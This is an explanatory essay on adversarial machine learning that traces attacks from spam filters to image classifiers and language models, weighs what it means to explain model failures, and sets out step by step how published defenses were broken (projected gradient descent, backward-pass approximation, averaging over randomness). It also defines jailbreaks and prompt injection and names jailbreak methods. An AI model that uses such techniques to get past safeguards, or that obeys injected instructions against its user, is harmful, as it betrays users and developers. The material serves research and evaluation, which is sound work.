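# Whether accumulated attacks on AI models explain why the models fail

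## Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and the two kinds of research on them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how trained models behave when somebody tries to make them fail. Its best-known object is the adversarial example, an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the usual illustration, in which a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels) correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second photograph that a person cannot tell from the first. Most of these models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training tunes the parameters on examples until the outputs are right. Since about 2022, much of the field has moved on to language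 models, where the attacker writes text and usually wants a forbidden answer.

An attack trick is an input or technique that makes a model fail, offered without an account of why it works. Explaining the failure requires identifying what in the data, the training or the inside of the network produces it, and researchers can publish any number of tricks without doing that. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept both security work on real systems and scientific work on causes as good reasons to do this research, and ask researchers to state which they are doing.

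Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who has broken many published defenses, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples that stopped at 13,697 entries in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda's continuation of the list had added another 2,806 by 1 September 2026. These totals mix attacks, defenses and explanations, and a text classifier picks the newer entries, so they measure the size of the field but are little help in judging how much of it explains why models fail.

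### The formal problem

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the model. The attacker looks for a change $d$ such that

$$f(x+d) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|d\| \le e .$$

The number $e$ is the perturbation budget. For images, researchers usually measure the size of $d$ by the largest change to any single colour value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a common budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) spell out the assumption that such a small change cannot turn a cat into a dog. Under this assumption, the model is wrong if its answer changes, so nobody has to look at the picture to decide whether the attack succeeded.

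Real attackers face no such limit, as Carlini and colleagues concede. They defend the budget on the grounds that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser limits, and that it is exact enough for researchers to compare results. A model that passes may still fail under a larger or more unusual change.

### Projected gradient descent

Random changes are a poor way to find $d$. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added heavy random noise to handwritten digits (standard deviation 1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1). About half of the digits still got the right label, though a person could hardly read them. Changes computed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

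The computation borrows from training. Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. That set of responses is the gradient. Training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the parameters alone, takes the gradient with respect to the input instead, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established the now standard version, projected gradient descent:

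1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign: up where an increase would raise the loss, down where a decrease would.
4. Project back into the budget. Any value that has strayed further than $e$ from its original goes back to the edge of the permitted range.
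5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times, then check the model's answer.

In symbols, with step size $a$ and with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + a \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

The procedure increases the loss, but it is called descent because this is equivalent to descending the negative of the loss. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. If the gradient's sign stays positive, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. If changes to other pixels later flip the sign, the value starts to decrease.

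Mądry and colleagues used these settings on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They also trained the network on such attacks, generated afresh as it learned, a method called adversarial training. Their network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. It got 56.1% right against an attack of one gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. The last figure is its robust accuracy, the share still correct under the strongest attack tried, which a better attack can only lower. To see how much further it might fall, they started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated points with higher loss.

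This procedure works on any network whose gradient the attacker can compute, and the attacker doesn't need to understand why the gradient points where it does.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a description of the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. An attacker with white-box access has the model and all its parameters, which projected gradient descent requires. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the answers. These answers sometimes include probabilities, and the number of queries is sometimes limited. Biggio and Roli (2017) add in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that even a black-box attacker always knows something about the target, such as that an image classifier takes pixels as input.

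A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model and build attacks on it that may transfer, meaning that they also work on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found some transfer even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, which suggested to them that the failures were not just accidents of one training run. How well this works depends on the substitute. The CIFAR10 network whose accuracy fell to 45.8% in the white-box test was 64.2% accurate against attacks built on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% accurate when the copy had never had adversarial training.

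Carlini and colleagues want defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, as cryptographers have since the nineteenth century. An attack designed with that knowledge, called an adaptive attack, often succeeds where a standard one fails, because some defenses hide the gradient without correcting the model's wrong answers (gradient masking).

### From images to text

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and uses a prompt to get a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, turn it against the intent of the user, who is usually the victim. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it for jailbreaks. His definition, reprinted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*,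 requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text.

The distinction between white-box and black-box access carries over to language models unchanged, as do transfer and the case for adaptive attacks. Rando and colleagues give several reasons why the formal problem does not carry over unchanged.

Text is discrete, so attackers cannot change a word by a small amount the way they can change a pixel value from 120 to 122. A step along the gradient usually lands on a point that does not correspond to any word. Attackers can instead pick the available word closest to the gradient's direction, but Rando and colleagues judge such searches on language models to be very inefficient and close to random search. They report that the strongest attacks often come from people.

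Jailbreak research also has no agreed limit on how much an attacker may change the input. Attacks on image classifiers need such a limit because a large enough change, such as replacing a cat with a dog, also changes the correct answer. A forbidden answer stays forbidden whatever the prompt, so a jailbreak can use any text of any length. Rando and colleagues describe an argument that this makes the defender's job easier, because the model only has to avoid producing certain outputs. They doubt it because an attacker can split a harmful request into parts that look harmless.

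The most serious loss is the definition of success, because there is no formula for harm. Researchers commonly ask a second language model to judge the output, and some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a useless one. A defense can also look nearly perfect just because its filter resembles the judge. These problems affect the standard measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which an attack achieves its goal. The rate can also change greatly depending on whether researchers count attempts or requests. If an attacker tries each of 50 requests 100 times and gets through once on each, the success rate is 1% of attempts but 100% of requests.

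Two of these differences were already present in attacks on spam filters and malware detectors. The inputs were discrete, and attackers never had to make their changes invisible, only to keep the advertisement readable or the malicious program working. But success was easy to judge, because a spam message either reached the inbox or did not. Prompt injection often has a similarly clear test, such as whether the model sent the email, while jailbreaks mostly lack one.

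### From spam filters to language models

The record begins with spam. *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, January 2003) describes eleven tricks that spammers used against filters that score a message by its words. Some tricks added innocent words where the reader would not see them, and others broke up telltale words so that people could still read them but filters could not recognise them. Graham-Cumming drew a lesson from each trick, usually a way to counter it.

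In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) sought an alternative to endlessly repairing filters by hand. They described a game in which the spammer loses something with every change to a message and gains something if it gets through. The spammer chooses the changes that reverse the filter's decision with the smallest loss, provided that loss is less than the gain, and the filter is adjusted to anticipate those changes. The game assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped this assumption and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a simple filter to beat it. Researchers came to understand the weakness of linear filters, which add up a weight for each word, quite well. The attacker changes the words with the largest weights. Biggio and Roli describe a defense based on this, in which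 the weight is spread more evenly so that the spammer has to change more words.

Many then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks, according to Biggio and Roli. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack beat a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files on only 0.025% of files. The attack did poorly because it was suited to linear models, though they suspected that nonlinearity itself gave protection. Both men then worked with Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) on *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which was first presented in 2013 and put online later. Its attack followed the gradient instead. It nearly always evaded a linear PDF detector after adding 5 to 10 keywords, and it evaded nonlinear detectors too, some of them only when it also imitated harmless files. Using a substitute model trained on just 100 files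 worked almost as well as having full knowledge of the detector. The algorithm already included the projection step that Mądry and colleagues used four years later.

Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in the same year, but with a different aim. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to interpret what image networks had learned, and expected that the smallest change able to alter a network's answer would visibly change the object or its background. Instead, the change was almost imperceptible. Researchers immediately tried to explain this. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth alone could not be the cause.

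Research on adversarial examples then grew quickly. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures in two years, and by November 2019 the full list that Carlini (2018) linked from his reading guide had passed 1,000 papers. Carlini (2022) recalls in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* that researchers at first competed with bespoke heuristics for fooling a network, which were hard to adapt to defended networks, and that plain gradient descent replaced them. Researchers published many defenses between 2017 and 2020, and most were broken. They also proposed explanations, including that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini contrasted the leap in image generation since 2014 with how little robustness had improved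 since 2013, though he allowed that researchers had clearly become better at evaluating defenses properly.

Language models then became the main target. Rando and colleagues trace prompt injection to 2022 and cite jailbreak papers from 2023 on, whose methods include role-play, social engineering, very long inputs and machine-generated strings of gibberish. The result is another list of attacks, like the list of spammers' tricks from twenty years earlier. Explanations have again started to follow. One is that a model's training to be helpful competes with its training to refuse.

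So the history can be read as a cycle in which people collect attacks, some try to explain them, the models change, and the collecting starts over. Biggio and Roli supply the best evidence for this reading. They complain that deep learning researchers independently rediscovered techniques that security researchers already had, namely iterative projected attacks and the use of substitute models against defenses that hide the gradient. Carlini admits that he had not read the earlier work when he wrote his most influential paper, but doubts that reading it would have changed much, because the problems were different enough to need new approaches.

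The dates also don't fit the pattern as neatly as the summary suggests. Szegedy and colleagues found their examples while trying to understand networks, and the first explanations for deep networks came before most of the attacks and defenses. Three generations of models is a small sample for establishing a pattern. A better test is whether an explanation developed for one generation predicted failures in the next before anyone searched for them by trial and error.

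## What it would mean to understand why a model fails

Researchers often present an attack as a step towards understanding the model. Whether it is one depends on what their paper contributes. A paper can prove that a failure exists, provide a method that reliably finds failures, identify a pattern that holds across models, or explain what causes the failure. Some papers do several of these.

A single example is enough to prove that a failure exists. *Attack papers are case studies* (2018), a post on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, compares attack papers to case studies, which can show that something is possible but are poor evidence of how common it is. The value of an attack paper also depends on what people believed beforehand. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, give the example of return-oriented programming.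 People commonly assumed that attackers who could not inject malicious code into a program could not make it do anything malicious, until researchers did so by stringing together pieces of the program's own legitimate code. People learn much less from an attack on a system that everybody already thought insecure, and Herley and van Oorschot complain that attack papers too often don't state which hypothesis they test.

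Researchers can use a method such as projected gradient descent to measure how often a model fails. In his talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini told other researchers that the field had become really good at generating adversarial examples and asked what should come next. He said he did not care whether a defense was robust, as long as people learned something new.

Attacks regularly transfer between models, which counts against any explanation that blames the accidents of one training run. Kotyan (2023) makes a related point in *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning*, a student's term project. He thinks universal perturbations, single changes that fool a model on most images, reveal something about the model as a whole, while a change computed for one image mostly measures robustness.

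With a causal account, researchers can also say how the failure would change if its cause were different.

### Four tests

Causal accounts are easy to propose, because a network has many properties and most of them can be made to look guilty after the fact. A good one should pass four tests:

1. Prediction: it predicts failures that nobody used in forming it.
2. Intervention: changing the supposed cause changes the failure.
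3. Scope: it holds for other models and other attacks.
4. Defenses: it tells researchers in advance which defenses will fail.

The linear spam filter shows that an account can pass. Such a filter computes a score

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n ,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ appears in the message and 0 if it does not, and $w_i$ is the weight of that word. Suppose the filter blocks any message that scores above 5, and a message contains five suspicious words with weights 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1. It scores 10. The spammer disguises the first word, the score drops to 4, and the message gets through. The proposed explanation is that the filter fails so easily because its weight sits on so few words.

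Anyone who knows the weights can predict, without trying any attacks, which word the spammer should disguise. If the designer spreads the same total evenly, at 2 per word, the spammer has to disguise three words instead of one, so changing the cause changes the failure. The account covers every filter that adds up weights but does not extend to other filters, as Šrndić and Laskov's failed attack on a nonlinear detector showed. It also implies that a rule catching one misspelling of the heavy word will fail, because the word's weight is still 6 and the spammer can misspell it another way.

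The fourth test needs some care with deep networks, because someone who predicted that every defense would fail would have been right most of the time without understanding anything. An account deserves credit only if we can also use it to predict which defenses will hold up or how a particular one will break.

### Causes and interventions

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, bases a theory of causal explanation on the difference between predicting an outcome and being able to change it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but tampering with the barometer cannot prevent one, because air pressure drives both the reading and the weather. If an experimenter chose readings at random and fixed the dial at each one, the readings would no longer predict storms.

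Woodward calls this kind of manipulation an intervention. Suppose the claim is that $X$ causes $Y$. Slightly simplified, an intervention $I$ on $X$ has to meet these conditions:

- $I$ changes $X$, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
- According to the claim, this change in $X$ should change $Y$.
- $I$ affects $Y$ only through $X$.
- $I$ is not correlated with other causes of $Y$.

In a drug trial, $X$ is the drug and $Y$ is recovery. Patients who learn that they are getting the drug may improve because they are hopeful, in which case the experimenter has affected $Y$ other than through $X$.

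Gradient masking creates the same problem for experiments on neural networks. Say researchers believe that a network fails because it relies on non-robust features. They retrain it to rely on them less, and attacks succeed less often. If the retraining also masked the gradient, that alone may explain the drop, and the result is not evidence that the features caused the failures. Researchers therefore need adaptive attacks to test explanations as well as defenses.

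By Woodward's standard, even an attack on its own explains why the network mislabelled a particular picture. The attacker changes some pixels and nothing else, and the answer changes, so changing the pixels caused the wrong answer. To find out why the network is so sensitive to those pixels, researchers have to vary the network, its training or its data.

For Woodward, a relationship can explain even if it has exceptions, as long as it holds under at least some interventions. The range over which it holds can be wider or narrower. This suits a field whose models keep changing, and it means that an account can partially pass the third test, as the one for linear filters does.

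### Mechanisms

Some models predict superbly and explain very little. The standard example in Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse of a nerve cell. Their term for the sodium current is

$$G_{Na}\, m^3 h\, (V - V_{Na}) ,$$

where $G_{Na}$ is the greatest conductance the membrane can have for sodium, $V$ and $V_{Na}$ are voltages, and $m$ and $h$ vary with voltage and time. One can read $m^3h$ as the probability that three particles in the membrane have moved into position and that a fourth is not blocking the way. Hodgkin and Huxley had this picture in mind but insisted that they had no evidence for it. Equations of a very different form, they wrote, would probably have predicted the data equally well. The explanation came later, when others found the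 protein channels that open and close in the membrane.

Craver calls the particle story a how-possibly model, a guess at a mechanism that could produce the behaviour. A how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it. He also warns about filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which can stand in for an activity nobody has identified. These terms are common in writing about neural networks. They are harmless as placeholders, but a reader can easily mistake "the network encodes the wrong feature" for an explanation.

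Someone who understands a mechanism should also know what stops it. The poison tetrodotoxin, for example, prevents action potentials by blocking sodium channels. A working defense similarly prevents a model's failures, and an account of those failures is incomplete if it doesn't explain why the defense works.

It is less clear that every explanation has to describe the model's internal parts. Woodward thinks that the ideal gas law, together with the temperature and volume, gives a simple but genuine explanation of why the pressure in a heated container rose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science denies that the law explains why gases expand when heated, because the law only describes that they do. They answer different questions, and both seem right. If researchers showed by intervention that a certain pattern in the training data makes networks easier to fool, they would have a causal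 explanation. A mechanistic explanation would also trace what the pattern does inside the network, for instance through superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

### Progress and the dispute over security as a science

An explanation can also be judged by its history. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos assesses whole research programmes instead of single theories. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme is progressive if each new version predicts facts that earlier versions, rival programmes and common opinion did not, and if some of those predictions come true. Lakatos's favourite example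 is Halley's comet, which returned decades after Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where it would appear. In a degenerating programme, supporters only adjust the theory to fit facts they already know.

A theory of adversarial examples that gains an extra clause after every new attack will fit all the known attacks but still be degenerating in Lakatos's sense. The first test therefore counts only failures that nobody used to form the theory. But Lakatos also thought that every research programme has unexplained anomalies and that a young one may need decades to develop, so one failed prediction is not enough to discard an explanation of why networks fail.

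His earlier work on mathematics also applies to attacks. It examines the conjecture that for any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the corners minus the edges plus the faces equal 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians can respond by finding the hidden assumption in the proof that the hollow cube violates, which improves the proof. They can also keep excluding solids that violate the conjecture, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this threatens to leave an empty theorem, true of exactly those solids of which it is true. Similarly, the designers of a broken defense can look for the assumption that the attack violated, or they can rule the attack out of the threat model. After enough exclusions, their claim that the defense works is also empty, because it covers only the attacks that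 the defense already stops.

Herley and van Oorschot doubt that security researchers apply such standards. They start from Karl Popper's view that a scientific claim must risk being refuted. Observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure, since it may fail tomorrow. So nobody can refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security, because that would require showing that a system without it is secure. One of their examples is the rule that passwords must contain digits and special characters. Experts recommended it in 1978, assuming it would push people towards random-looking passwords. Few people seem to have checked this assumption for about three decades, and when researchers did, they found it was false.

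Herley and van Oorschot dispute the view that security is special because it has an intelligent opponent and that nature, by contrast, does not adapt to what engineers build. They argue that biologists also study things that adapt, such as pathogens, and that most sciences have no universal laws like those of physics. They accept that results about particular software may not last, which is a real worry for a result about one language model.

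In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym reject the question of whether security is a science. They trace many of the complaints that it isn't to logical empiricism, a school whose views later philosophers largely modified or rejected, and would rather ask why a scientific process is producing unsatisfactory results. Spring adds in a post on Bentham's Gaze that security work already looks a lot like other sciences. They may be right that it is a science, and for adversarial examples their question is the more useful one. The four tests are one way to pursue it, since an explanation can fail them in different ways.

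### Hard cases

A complete list of every input on which a model fails, with no rule behind it, would be perfectly accurate about that model but would fail all four tests. It would fail even the first, because there would be no failures left to predict. Craver quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk's remark that Hodgkin and Huxley could have put part of their model in lookup tables, and this list would be such a table. It would also be enormous. A CIFAR10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8 allows up to 17 settings for each, so a single photograph can have as many as $17^{3072}$ variants, a number with 3,780 digits. Even if somebody had the list, it would be useless after the next round of training.

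An attack that works on every model for unknown reasons is much more informative, but it is still only a regularity. Woodward uses an example to show why stability is not enough. If all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day are dimes, that stays true wherever Mars is, but a penny put in the pocket would not turn into a dime. Trying the same attack on a hundred more models is a little like checking more positions of Mars. It shows how widely the attack works, but the cause could still be anything the models share.

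A proof that failures are unavoidable could explain them without offering a fix. But on Woodward's account, an explanation must show how one quantity depends on another. "Nothing can accelerate past the speed of light" rules something out without showing such a dependence, so on his account it does not explain, though he leaves open that there may be non-causal explanations. A theorem about classifiers could do better if it showed, for example, that the smallest change that causes an error shrinks as the number of pixels grows. Researchers could then vary the number of pixels and check the result. They would need to check real networks in any case, because a proof covers a mathematical system and, as Herley and van Oorschot stress, only observation can show whether a real network satisfies its assumptions.

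The last case is a fix that works although nobody knows why. A good drug trial can show that a drug cures a disease before anyone knows that it kills a bacterium. Researchers then have causal knowledge about the drug but have learned little about what caused the disease. A similar fix for neural networks would pass part of the second test, since changing something changes the failure, but researchers would not know which of their changes mattered. They could find out by comparing fixed and unfixed networks, so the fix would be a good place to start.

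### Is prediction and control enough?

An engineer might say that this asks for too much. People who use a model need it to fail rarely and need to know when it will fail. Hodgkin and Huxley won a Nobel Prize for equations that predicted nerve signals but did not give a mechanism for the changes in the membrane. Herley and van Oorschot themselves say that scientists should judge a mathematical model by its predictions, however odd its assumptions, and they accept that much of security is engineering. A plausible explanation full of filler terms can also do harm if it persuades a company that it has solved a problem when it has not, whereas a measured failure rate is at least based on observation. By the time researchers have worked out the mechanism in one model, its developer may have replaced that model.

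Much of this is right. An engineer would pass all four tests if they could say which attacks will work on next year's model, which defenses will stop them, and what to change so that the attacks fail. It would hardly matter whether anyone called that understanding. The disagreement is over whether collecting regularities can produce predictions that good.

Craver argues that a summary of past behaviour usually doesn't explain it, because an explanation shows when a regularity will break and a summary does not. He illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees that had learned to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. Povinelli gave them a tube with a trap in its floor, and three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut, which kept the peanut out of the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and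 harmless, these three still chose the far end. They seemed to have learned where to insert the stick without learning what the trap did.

The rule did the chimpanzees no harm, since the peanut still came out. Someone defending a model is worse off, because an attacker who knows the defense will look for the change that makes its rule fail. How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure does. The operator of a spam filter can see what got through yesterday and update the filter today, and may never need to know more. If a single successful attack does serious damage, the defender has to anticipate attacks that nobody has tried, and a record of old attacks is little help with that unless somebody knows why the old ones worked.

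## How often defenses of image classifiers were broken

An attack tests a defense fairly only if the attacker has taken the defense into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is fully specified, by an attacker who can use every detail of it and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defenders then change something, the attacker starts again on the new version.

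An attack can be strong without being adaptive. Projected gradient descent searches more thoroughly with 10,000 steps than with 20, but it may still fail if the defense hides the gradient. Carlini and colleagues note in their 2019 guidelines that researchers tuned even the best existing attacks on existing defenses. At their default settings, these attacks may do badly against a new defense that is no more robust than earlier ones. The attacker also has to respect the defender's threat model. A wrong answer at a budget of 16/255 does not refute a claim of robustness at 8/255, though it may show that the defense has little practical use.

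### Gradient masking

A defense masks gradients if following them no longer leads to the nearby inputs on which the model fails. This requires no special design. A classifier computes a score for each class, and the usual loss depends on the probability that these scores give to the correct class. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change which is highest, so the classifier gives the same answers. But it brings the winning class's probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every colour value. Dividing its scores by a constant made the measurement of its robustness much more accurate.

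Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defense can have this effect by design. It can include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It can behave randomly, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Or it can pass the image through a very long chain of computations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control before it reaches the input.

Masking usually leaves signs. Without it, an attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and an attacker who has the parameters should do better than one who does not. An attacker who can change the pixels without limit should always succeed, because he can replace the whole picture. Athalye and colleagues noticed such a sign in thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. Its reported accuracy was 80% against an attacker with the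 parameters but only 67% against attacks built on another network. Because the attacker who knew more had done worse, something was wrong with the attack that used the parameters.

### Approximating the backward pass

Computing a gradient takes two passes through a model, a forward pass from the input to the loss and a backward pass from the loss to the input. The backward pass multiplies the derivatives of the model's parts, so if one derivative is zero, the whole gradient is zero.

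Suppose a defense $g$ rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before a classifier $f$ sees the image. A value of 118 becomes 128, and so do 117 and 119, so the derivative is zero. But an attacker with a budget of 8 can lower the value to 110, which rounds to 96. To find such changes, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Run the forward pass with the rounding in place.
2. Run the backward pass through $f$ alone, which gives the gradient at the rounded image $g(x)$.
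3. Pretend that $g$ returned its input unchanged, and use this gradient as if it were the gradient at $x$.
4. Move $x$ by one step, project it back into the budget and repeat.

With $L$ for the loss of the classifier, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

If the gradient at 128 points toward a lower value, steps of 2 take the pixel from 118 to 110. The classifier's input doesn't change at first, then drops by 32, four times the attacker's budget.

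Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The technique also works for parts that change the image a lot, if the attacker can find a smooth function that resembles the part. To attack thermometer encoding, they replaced each abrupt switch from zero to one with a gradual ramp, but only on the backward pass. Accuracy at a budget of about 8/255 fell from 50% to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

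Treating part of a defense as if it did nothing is a bad approximation when that part changes the image a lot. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change an ordinary image, with diffusion purifiers. These use an image generator to add noise to a picture and remove it again, in the hope that the attacker's change disappears with the noise. Purifiers considerably alter even unattacked pictures, and this shortcut works much less well on them, so its failure against a purifier is weak evidence that the purifier is robust.

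### Averaging over randomness

Other defenses resize the image at random or switch off random parts of the network. A step that raises the loss under one random setting may lower it under the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation, is to look for a change that works on average:

1. Draw $n$ random settings $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of the defense.
2. Compute the gradient at the current input under each setting.
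3. Average these gradients and take a step in the direction of the average.
4. Draw new settings and repeat.

This is legitimate because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x L_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L_{r_i}(x) .$$

The attack takes about $n$ times as much computing, but $n$ can be small. Athalye and colleagues found that 10 settings were enough against a defense that randomly switches off neurons. Another defense resizes and pads the image at random. The paper that introduced it had dismissed an attack over many settings as "computationally impossible", and the strongest attack it reported left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Averaging reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

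### Four re-evaluations

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined all ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. A detector only has to recognise that somebody has altered an image, not label the image correctly, so each one depends on an assumption about how adversarial examples differ from ordinary images.

Carlini and Wagner attacked each of the ten detectors with different amounts of knowledge. Six worked much less well than their creators believed, even against an attacker who did not know there was a detector. Against an attacker who knew everything, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector, a network retrained with an additional class for adversarial examples, caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner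 attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and on average had to change the image only about 10% more than before the retraining.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) concluded that properties people had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. This adds to knowledge because any explanation based on a fixed statistical property of adversarial examples now has to account for examples that lack it.

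A year later Athalye and colleagues used a stricter selection rule, taking every defense accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker and did not come with a proof. Seven of the nine masked gradients. Attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, though one of the six was a detection method that its creators said they had not intended as a defense. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. The attacks could not push the other two, which both used adversarial training, below their claimed accuracy.

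*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that the share of defenses whose creators had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. To see whether better testing had led to better defenses, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected thirteen from three leading conferences, at most one for each idea, and published the result for every one. They broke all thirteen and reduced most of them to the accuracy of a baseline model. The creators of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and the creators of the thirteenth did not reply.

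Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine defenses that run an optimisation on every new image, either to clean it before classification or to adjust the network to it (*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*). They chose the nine to represent the variety of such methods. All nine papers had overstated their defenses' robust accuracy, by about 5 percentage points to more than 50.

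They also measured each underlying network without its defense. Four of the defenses had made an already robust network weaker, and a fifth had made no difference. The largest improvement was from 0.0% to 33.7%, for a defense whose creators had reported 69.71%. That defense took 176 times as much computing as the network alone. So "broken" can describe a defense that did harm, one that did nothing, or one that gave about half the protection its creators reported.

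### Whether the causes were new

In 2017 the main problem was that hardly anyone had tried an adaptive attack. In 2018 several teams had tried to attack their own defenses but could not get past the masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues had to develop techniques to do it. Later problems mostly had familiar causes. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for any of their thirteen attacks, and many of the defenses' creators had reused an attack that once beat a different defense.

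Tramèr and colleagues identified one fault that is separate from masking. Some evaluations used a loss that poorly reflected whether an attack had succeeded, so even a perfect search could have ended at an image the model labelled correctly. One defense they studied masked gradients on purpose by keeping only the largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero, so that a tiny change to the image scrambled the pattern of surviving values. The nine defenses from 2022 had randomness and long chains of computation, problems that Athalye and colleagues had described four years earlier.

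In 2024, a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere failed for the same reasons. It takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. As an unusual argument for it, its creators started from a blank image and, with no limit on the changes, searched for one the network would classify as a cat. The result had cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were usable and that the network relied on features people would recognise. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues nevertheless reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR10 from 62% to 11% in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024).

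They measured how much each known technique contributed. Plain projected gradient descent with 500 steps left the defense with 54.0% accuracy. They then built the attack on a copy of the defense that combined verdicts by a simple average instead of the unusual rule. Transferring this attack to the real defense lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. In the first version of the attack, one of the defense's creators found a coding error that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget.

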